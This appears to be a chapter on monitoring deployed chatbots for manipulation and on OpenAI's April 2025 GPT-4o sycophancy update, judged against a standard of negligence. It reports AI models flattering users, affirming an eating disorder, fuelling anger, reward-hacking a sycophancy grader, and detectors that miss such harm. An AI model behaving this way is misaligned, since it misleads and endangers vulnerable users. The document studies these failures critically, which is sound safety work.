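Developers of companion apps need to test the relationships users form with the companion, as well as its replies. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also dependence and disruption to school and social life. They could feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers call for chatbot memory that users control and for healthy ways to disengage.

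A careful company would test what its AI companion does when a user says goodbye, mentions a new friend, asks it to forget something or tries to delete the app. It would also test whether the companion encourages other relationships. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, describes teenagers who tried to stop using companions and failed, and notes that restricting access may not help with the loneliness that often leads to such use.

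Simulated conversations cannot reproduce the attachment a user forms over six months. So before opening a companion app to teenagers, the company should release it to a limited number of consenting adults and have clinicians check on them over several months.

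## Monitoring after release

Besides testing before release, developers need post-deployment monitoring, which means watching how a released model behaves and affects people in real use. A trial with consenting adults can show how a companion app affects a few hundred people over several months, but the app may then gain millions of users, including people no trial would have admitted. The company will also keep changing the app, and a new memory feature or a revised prompt can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have found.

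Monitoring works only if the team looks for the harms that are occurring. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material when ChatGPT began drawing some users into delusions. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so the company did not know how common the disturbing conversations were.

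The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives eleven examples of monitoring methods. They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, regular talks with affected people, searches of public forums, support for outside researchers, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method. Some items, such as searching for known malware, are better suited to monitoring for cyberattacks than for manipulation. The list does not specifically mention following the same users over time, which is the best way to detect growing dependence.

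### Grading a sample of conversations

A developer can have an LLM judge read a sample of real conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with chats from users whose settings allow it. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same follow-up question instead of taking the obvious next step. The repetition annoyed the user, although each reply was harmless on its own.

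The judges also found some faults that users did not seem to have noticed. But a search that starts from unhappy users will miss a lot of flattery, because flattery makes people happy. It would probably miss the man in the manic episode. A developer should also grade a random sample of conversations, with extra ones about health, money and relationships.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic has a tool, Clio, for studying conversations without having staff read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain, it works roughly as follows:

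1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. The software discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information.
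5. Analysts browse the groups, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large company can hardly call the method too expensive.

Clio can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. It led Anthropic to a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. But sorting conversations by subject is easier than judging whether a reply manipulated someone. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, so if a chatbot drew twenty people into similar delusions, the group might be too small to appear. Clio also cannot show what people did after they closed the chat.

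### Complaints, surveys and outside researchers

Complaints can reach a company before it has built any detector for manipulation. In March 2025, OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. Someone with the authority to start an investigation has to read such messages together. Relatives should also be able to submit complaints, because they may notice a change before the user does. For example, a widower's daughter may notice that he has stopped phoning her.

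To measure slow changes, a company has to question the same people more than once. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, included a controlled study that followed users over time. The research led to a suggestion to encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. The MIT Media Lab article says that some people at OpenAI thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe harm. A break reminder is a small enough change that the company did not need strong evidence to try it, though a weak study may be a good reason to run a better one.

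Surveys need a comparison group, since many widowers become lonelier whether or not they use a chatbot. A company could give a new memory feature to a random half of the users who agree to take part, then ask both halves after one, three and six months how often they see friends. It should also try to reach people who stop answering, because they may be the worst affected.

Outside researchers can ask questions that a company would rather avoid. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each team used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing the originals. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.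 The process was slow. Badly worded questions also sometimes produced misleading categories, which researchers could not check against the conversations. None of the three projects was mainly about manipulation, though Oxford's examined how people felt while using Claude.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

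Incident reports cover individual cases of serious harm. The Code says that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories should keep track of it beforehand. In a case of suspected manipulation, investigators would need to know which version of the model the person used, what instructions it had and what its memory contained. The Code also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

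### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could "disempower" someone:

- Reality distortion: the person comes to believe something false. For example, Claude confirms that the government is following them.
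- Value judgment distortion: the person adopts Claude's moral verdicts in place of their own, for example on whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the person hands over decisions that ought to reflect their values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it.

A small model removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers could rarely see what users believed or did afterwards, so the ratings describe the potential for harm. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

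| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

At the observed rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users seemed severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300.

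The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never return to the conversation to say so.

These figures don't measure how often manipulation occurs. The most common route to reality distortion was sycophantic agreement, which can be manipulative. But users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and someone who asks for a breakup message has not necessarily had their reasoning weakened. The ratings are also rough. They fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level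 whenever the human rating wasn't "severe".

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed dependence that grew over many conversations. To study trends, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or users began rating different kinds of conversations. A developer can separate some of these causes by running the same set of test conversations on every version of its model. If the test results stay the same while the problem becomes more common in real use, the users have probably changed.

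### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of serious trouble. By February 2026 the service had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October 2025 rates still held, the numbers would be:

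| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

Some people belong to more than one group. The first two rows mostly describe people's condition when they came to ChatGPT and do not show that it harmed them. Judging the product requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly to these people. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real use, but it did not publish the rates that remained. A 65% cut leaves a rate of 3.5% if the old rate was 10%, and 0.35% if it was 1%.

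More recent figures count different things. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This figure counts the company's actions and gives little idea of how many users were in danger.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 0.1% of a service's conversations are manipulative, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it flags 950 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and 9,990 of the rest, so only 950 of its 10,940 flags, about 9%, are correct. Reading the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 910 hours, or a week's work for 23 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing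 material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

A company can reduce the work by running a second detector on the flagged conversations. If the second were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 900 real cases and 100 false alarms, so 90% of its flags would be correct. But two language models often make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. The company can also search where manipulation is more common. If 2% of conversations about relationships were manipulative, about two thirds of the original detector's flags there would be correct.

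The number of flags is a poor estimate of how much manipulation there is. In the example, the detector flags 1.09% of conversations, about eleven times the true rate of manipulation. The company can correct for false alarms if it knows how common they are, but a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the company believed that rate was 0.9% when it was 1%, it would estimate that 0.2% of conversations were manipulative, twice the true figure. Reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of the flagged conversations every month, even when there are too many to read in full.

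Developers also need to know what the detector misses. Only about one unflagged conversation in 20,000 is manipulative, so reading a few hundred at random would probably turn up none. It would be better to test the detector on known examples of manipulation and count how many it catches. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards let some content through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

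How certain the company should be that a flag is right depends on what it will do in response. A chatbot can respond to a doubtful flag by answering more carefully, which does little harm if the flag is wrong. A trained person should read the conversation before the company contacts a user's family or the police.

### Why satisfaction scores are poor warnings

Users may rate a chatbot well even when it harms them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, often including regret. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they still thought the belief was true.

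The Oxford researchers in Anthropic's pilot also found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and to feel more positive when it was warm. A company that tracked only user satisfaction might therefore mistake an honest correction for a fault and flattery for an improvement. A sudden rise in approval after an update deserves as much investigation as a sudden fall.

### The privacy objection

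People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A stranger who reads such a confession intrudes on the person who wrote it, even if nothing else happens, and people who fear that strangers will read their chats may stop asking for help. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information.

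Tools like Clio are the best available answer to privacy concerns about monitoring, since they let analysts learn about a pattern without reading anyone's messages. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that layers of safeguards without a formal guarantee can still let private details leak. Researchers at Imperial College London, who audited the data from Anthropic's pilot at the company's request, could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues think the audit should have assumed a more capable attacker.

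Privacy also conflicts with helping particular people. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. To detect a danger that builds up over weeks, a company must keep information for weeks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help the widower.

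Privacy is a good reason to limit monitoring, but not to go without it. A company whose staff already read chats to improve its product cannot consistently say that privacy prevents it from checking whether the product harms people. It should use aggregate data where that is enough, have staff read only what they need to, and delete notes on a fixed date. It should also keep safety records away from its advertising and sales teams, because a list of lonely or frightened users would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

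### What to do with a finding

Companies have often designed monitoring to catch users who break the rules. OpenAI, for example, may revoke a user's access if they seem to be planning violence. But when the chatbot is at fault, the company has to act on its own product.

A developer should decide in advance which findings will make it act, because a team that has just launched a popular update will be tempted to explain away bad news. Suppose reviewers confirm that a shop's chatbot guilt-trips customers in 2 of every 10,000 conversations. The shop might decide to investigate if the rate doubles, and to withdraw the current version within a day if it reaches 10 in 10,000. It would need large samples, since 10,000 conversations could contain from zero to five cases by chance even if the rate hasn't changed. For more serious harms, such as encouraging a suicidal user to hide their plans, one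 confirmed case should be enough to start an investigation.

The Code's release rule still applies once a model is on the market, so a signatory may have to withdraw or recall a model whose risk is no longer acceptable. Companies can do this quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back an update that made its model flatter users. They need to keep the previous version ready and check that it does not have the same fault.

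A rollback does not undo what people believe or have bought. The shop should tell customers who bought warranties under pressure what happened and offer them refunds. A company whose chatbot has overpraised business plans could tell affected users when this happened and suggest they get a second opinion before investing. A company should consult a clinician before messaging someone who may be psychotic, since a blunt warning could become part of the delusion. It should then turn the conversations that revealed the fault into new tests, either with users' permission or with invented details replacing the real ones, and audit the training rewards that may have caused the fault.

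### Warnings after sale and drug safety

American product law offers a partial model for these duties. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary that not every state follows, says a seller should warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would. A reasonable seller would do so if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. A chatbot company can usually identify and reach its users more easily than a lawnmower maker can, because it has their accounts. It can also fix every copy of its product at once, so a warning alone will rarely be enough.

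Drug regulation goes further by organising the search for harm. A trial with 3,000 patients may well miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, so regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after a drug goes on sale. American manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, even if they doubt that the drug was responsible. Unlike a chatbot company, which mostly sees its own reports, regulators can compare reports from many companies. But regulators often do not know how many people took a drug without trouble, while a chatbot company can count its conversations.

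Individual reports are least informative when the harm is common anyway. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its release, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people who took it would have had heart attacks without it, so a doctor treating one patient could not tell whether the drug had caused the heart attack. Loneliness and suicidal thoughts are also common, so a chatbot company needs comparison groups to tell whether its product contributes to them.

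## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 judged by this standard

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, and withdrew the update within days. The company then published an unusually full account of what went wrong, so outsiders can compare its precautions with what due care required. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

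### From training to rollback

OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately and combined the promising ones into a single model. The April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In its longer account, published in May 2025, OpenAI explained that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the old training favoured candid answers over flattering ones by 5 points, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 2 points towards flattery. Any one change would leave candid answers 3 points ahead, but all three together would put flattering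 ones ahead by 1.

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with questions about suicide and health. Only these could normally block a launch.
- In hands-on "vibe checks", some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.
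- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the model.

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. The company's only grounds for holding back the update were the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

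The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A *New York Times* investigation, republished by Khaleej Times, suggests that the testers' warning was more specific. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the update, which employees called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts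 could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but left it out of their formal test results.

### Flattery and manipulation in the update

Much of what users mocked was plain flattery. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This was sycophantic, but it hardly manipulated someone who was making fun of the chatbot. The same reply could more plausibly manipulate a sincere user with savings to invest, who would get praise instead of the assessment they had asked for. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that people might make "meaningful life decisions" on such advice.

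Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Since the user had asked for such affirmations, the reply was closer to harmful obedience than to manipulation, though it could still weaken an ill person's judgment.

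The best evidence of manipulation is OpenAI's admission that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A reply that stokes someone's anger makes it harder for them to think and pushes them towards acting. On Klenk's account, even ordinary flattery may count as manipulative, because the thumbs-up signal rewarded replies that pleased users, whether or not those replies showed them any reasons. But OpenAI has not published how often the model did any of these things, so the case against the company is stronger on sycophancy than on manipulation.

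### What OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented

OpenAI had several warnings that rewarding approval could produce flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. In February 2025, members of the team that shapes ChatGPT's behaviour had said they wanted to eliminate "empty praise", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*. Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues had shown that training on simulated thumbs-ups could produce manipulation. They blamed imperfect feedback rather than their training method, so a company had no reason to think that using another method would make it safe.

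Adding the thumbs signal was not careless in itself, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The missing precaution was an audit of the combined rewards, which might have taken a small team several days using a few hundred matched pairs of candid and flattering answers. OpenAI could also have tried using negative ratings alone. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that people click thumbs-down out of frustration, whereas thumbs-ups may reward answers that merely keep them engaged. But users may also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth, so OpenAI would still have needed the audit.

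The A/B test was a poor check on this change. It measured ratings, preferences and usage, which partly overlapped with the thumbs-ups the model had been trained to earn. To find out whether the model was more helpful or just more flattering, OpenAI could have had an LLM judge grade a sample of the trial conversations.

The most obvious omission was a sycophancy test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so the method was publicly known. OpenAI has not published what a test would have cost, but $100,000, including staff time, is a generous guess. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a serious fault and a 50% chance that the test would catch it. The test was worth running if a fault would do more than $100,000 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5) = $2 million of harm, or 0.4 cents for each of 500 million users. Even if the test cost ten times as much, the threshold would be only 4 cents per user.

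Delaying the launch to investigate the testers' warning would have cost more. If a week's delay cost $5 million and the other figures stayed the same, it would be worthwhile only if a fault would do at least $100 million of harm. But the warning was evidence of a fault. If it raised the probability of one to 50%, the threshold would fall to $20 million, or 4 cents per user. The case for the delay is easier to dispute than the case for the test, since nobody knows the right figures. Still, the old version was working, and the testers had given a reason to read more transcripts before replacing it.

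OpenAI handled the first days after release much better. It monitored early use, recognised the problem within two days and had a previous version ready. This reduced the harm but does not excuse the missing test, because the update was in effect tested on hundreds of millions of people.

### No fault, negligence or recklessness

Lambert makes the best case that the update was an honest mistake. He estimates that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before release, and almost all of them looked good. Models often feel odd in ways that testers struggle to describe, and researchers learn to trust measurements over hunches. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and says of the leading people who train models' behaviour that increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

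This is a good answer to an accusation of malice but a weaker one to negligence. Lambert himself writes that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its tests, and took a risk by training on user data without sufficient controls. A company that checks hundreds of things can still be careless if it fails to check something it has identified as important in its own rules.

The case for negligence is strong. OpenAI knew about the general danger of sycophancy, had forbidden it in its own specification, and added a signal likely to encourage it without running an inexpensive test. When experts then noticed something wrong, OpenAI launched the update without finding out what it was. OpenAI seems culpable for not knowing how sycophantic HH was, because it had not measured this.

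The argument doesn't establish whether a test would have caught the fault. Adler agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. In OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test, against 0.052 for the model that replaced it (lower is better). The test could therefore detect sycophancy even in a version that OpenAI had kept in use after the rollback. It would probably have detected it in HH too, although OpenAI designed the test with hindsight.

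Whether the launch was reckless depends on what the people who approved it knew. If they had read the Slack channel and understood that HH might endorse delusions or self-harm, but launched it anyway because people came back to it more often, they were reckless. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the *Times* that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But she was recalling debates that began in 2020 over a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. A manager in 2025 who heard that HH was gushing might have expected it to annoy users but not to endanger them. The public evidence does not show what the people who approved the launch knew, so recklessness is unproven.

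OpenAI can less easily plead ignorance about its choice of replacement. According to Khaleej Times, it went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

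Restoring GG in an emergency was reasonable because it was the quickest way to remove a worse version. Continuing to use GG needed a better justification, since OpenAI now knew about the problem and GPT-4o remained the default until August. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt, but later acknowledged that such changes have less effect than further training. The case that OpenAI was reckless is therefore stronger for its continued use of GG than for the launch, but it depends on how dangerous OpenAI believed GG to be and whether the company could have produced a safer version sooner.

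### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the incident, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good,
- add sycophancy tests to its release process,
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

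OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In addition to scoring the model offline, it measured a random sample of replies in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. It did not publish the underlying rates. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to score well with that particular grader. The A/B test results make this less worrying, but an independent grader would be a better check.

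OpenAI still launched GPT-5, its new default model, before it had tests for two closely related dangers: emotional reliance and conversations with users who may be delusional or manic. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from new tests of both. The mid-August version gave acceptable replies in only 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health cases. An October update raised these figures to 97.6% and 92.6%. The cases were deliberately hard, not typical. Even so, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it had known since at least May that its release process did not include its work on emotional reliance.

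By 2026, OpenAI was testing default models in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which is an improvement on checking single replies. But neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) nor its *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but outsiders can no longer follow the results from one default model to the next. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that OpenAI's mental-health measures check only whether a reply violated its policies. A reply could pass these checks while overpraising a user's business plan.

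The August 2026 release is the clearest test of the promise to block launches. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying it had seen no increase in bad replies during online trials and would keep monitoring the model and investigate the discrepancy.

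This looks uncomfortably like April 2025, when OpenAI also let good results from users outweigh a warning. But this time OpenAI looked for harmful replies in its online trials instead of relying on approval alone, and it published the bad result. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the May version. The release did not clearly break OpenAI's promise, which was to weigh the evidence, not to block every model that got worse on a test. A more cautious company would have explained the discrepancy before launch.

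OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update, but it has since communicated better. It published a system card for that August update, even though it described the new version of Sol as a model for everyday chats.

The commercial pressure continues. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year-end. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but people can also return because it flatters them.

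### What the public record leaves unknown

OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is also unclear whether the ratings were new. The company's first statement describes such ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, while its longer account describes an additional signal introduced in the April update.

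The number of people HH harmed is also unknown. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but the update lasted only a few days, and earlier and later versions were sycophantic too, so these crises cannot simply be blamed on it. A finding that OpenAI was careless would not establish that its carelessness injured any particular person.

OpenAI also has not said who approved the launch, which of the testers' comments they had read, or whether anyone proposed a delay. Those facts would help most in deciding whether the company was negligent or reckless. Lawyers in the suits over GPT-4o may be able to obtain the internal messages, which would be better evidence than OpenAI's account or employees' recollections.

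## Whether difficulty of detection excuses the developer

OpenAI could have tested its April 2025 update for flattery using a kind of test that other researchers had already published. A developer deserves more sympathy when no good test exists, and it may argue that it is not to blame for missing a problem nobody could detect. The opposite view is that developers should take more care when a danger can't be detected.

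### Three kinds of difficulty

A harm can be hard to detect in different ways:

- Unforeseeable harm: nobody could have expected harm of this kind. Suppose a voice chatbot's slow rhythm of speech made some people much easier to persuade, though no research had ever hinted at it. The developer is blameless, provided it kept up with the research.
- Hidden harm: developers know that this kind of harm occurs but cannot tell whether a given reply is an example. When a shop's chatbot says that a $60 warranty makes sense because money is tight, it may be advising one customer honestly and exploiting another.
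- Harm that is costly to find: a company could learn whether its companion app makes widowers lonelier by following several thousand users for six months, but the study would be expensive and would delay the release.

A developer can claim that a harm was unforeseeable only until someone publishes evidence of the danger. Williams and colleagues published such evidence in 2024 for manipulation learned from user approval. A developer also should not call a harm undetectable when it means that looking for it would be expensive. Cost may justify leaving out a study, but the developer then has to explain what the study would have cost and what harm it might have prevented. Hidden harm is the hardest case, because the developer knows about the danger but may be unable to find it by reading the model's replies.

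### The argument for excusing the developer

The excuse runs as follows:

1. A developer is to blame for harm only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution.
2. Nobody can reliably recognise manipulation in a model's outputs.
3. So no reasonable precaution against manipulation was available.
4. So the developer is not to blame.

The first premise is hard to deny. Strict liability makes careful companies pay for harm without making them blameworthy. The second premise is somewhat too strong, since readers and LLM judges detect manipulation better when they know the customer's situation, but it is close enough to true to accept for the sake of argument.

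The third step does not follow from the first two, because some precautions do not require detection. Surgeons can wash their hands even though they cannot see the bacteria on them. A developer can take at least four such precautions.

A developer that can't reliably detect manipulation can still change the rewards that encourage it. If a shop stops rewarding its warranty chatbot for sales, it removes one reason for the model to learn guilt-tripping, even if nobody can identify the guilt trips. The shop can check the new rewards with matched pairs of answers. An auditor writes the manipulative answer in each pair, so nobody has to recognise manipulation in real conversations. Changing the rewards is only a partial remedy, because a model can also learn sycophancy or sales patter from earlier training text and examples.

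A developer that has difficulty detecting manipulation can still limit what its chatbot does. For example, a shop that sells warranties could let the chatbot explain them but have customers buy them on an ordinary page that shows the price and the share of machines that break down. The shop could also let buyers cancel within 30 days. A parent who bought a warranty out of guilt might reconsider a week later, and the shop would not need to work out who had been pressured. A right to cancel would be less helpful to someone whose chatbot had convinced him over several months that he was a genius, because he would see nothing to cancel.

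A third option is to release the product in stages. If only 1% of users receive an update in its first month, it will do roughly 1% of the harm a full release would have done in that time. But if the company learns nothing during the month, it has only postponed the rest of the harm. Staged release is most useful when manipulation has effects that show up across a group. If 30% of the new version's warranty buyers cancel, compared with 15% of the old version's, the shop has good reason to stop and investigate, even if nobody can find a manipulative sentence in the transcripts.

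Finally, the developer can hold the product back. This always works, so a precaution is always available. A defender of the excuse must therefore argue that no precaution was worth its cost. That is a better argument, but it depends on how the cost of each precaution compares with the harm it could be expected to prevent.

### When the remaining precautions cost too much

In the earlier example of the Hand formula, an update had a 10% chance of containing a $100 million fault, and a $2 million test that caught half of all faults was worth buying. Now suppose that manipulation is so hard to recognise that the test catches only 10% of faults. The company could instead change its training rewards, which would certainly remove the fault:

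| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm averted | Worth taking alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that catches 50% of faults | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Test that catches 10% of faults | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| Change of rewards | $8 million | $10 million | Yes |
| The same change at a higher cost | $12 million | $10 million | No |

If the company has the better test, it does not also need to spend $8 million changing the rewards, because only $5 million of expected harm remains after the test. If it has only the weaker test, it can skip testing but has to change the rewards. Due care therefore costs $8 million instead of $2 million when the fault is harder to detect.

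If changing the rewards costs $12 million, neither precaution is worth its cost, and the company can have an excuse under the formula. The company still has to consider holding the update back, which would avert the same $10 million of expected harm but forfeit the update's value. It should not release the update if that value is $7 million to the company and everyone else together. If the value is $14 million, the company may release the update under the formula, and users bear the expected harm with no good negligence claim.

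Difficulty of detection can therefore raise the standard of care or excuse the developer, depending on what the next best precaution costs. A court should examine that cost closely, because the company has an interest in exaggerating it. Suppose $5 million of the $12 million is profit the company would lose on warranties that people would have bought out of guilt. That profit does not count as a burden, so the real cost is $7 million and the company should change the rewards after all.

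### The argument for requiring more care

When an electric drill overheats, its owner notices, switches it off and returns it. Other people read the owner's review and buy a different drill, so the maker loses money until it fixes the fault. Customers and competitors limit the damage even if the maker was careless.

Someone who does not know that a chatbot is manipulating them has no reason to stop using it, and may recommend it to friends. A rival with an honest chatbot may even lose customers because its answers are less flattering. On this argument, the developer owes more care when manipulation is hidden, because neither users' choices nor competition protects people from it and the developer's own precautions matter more.

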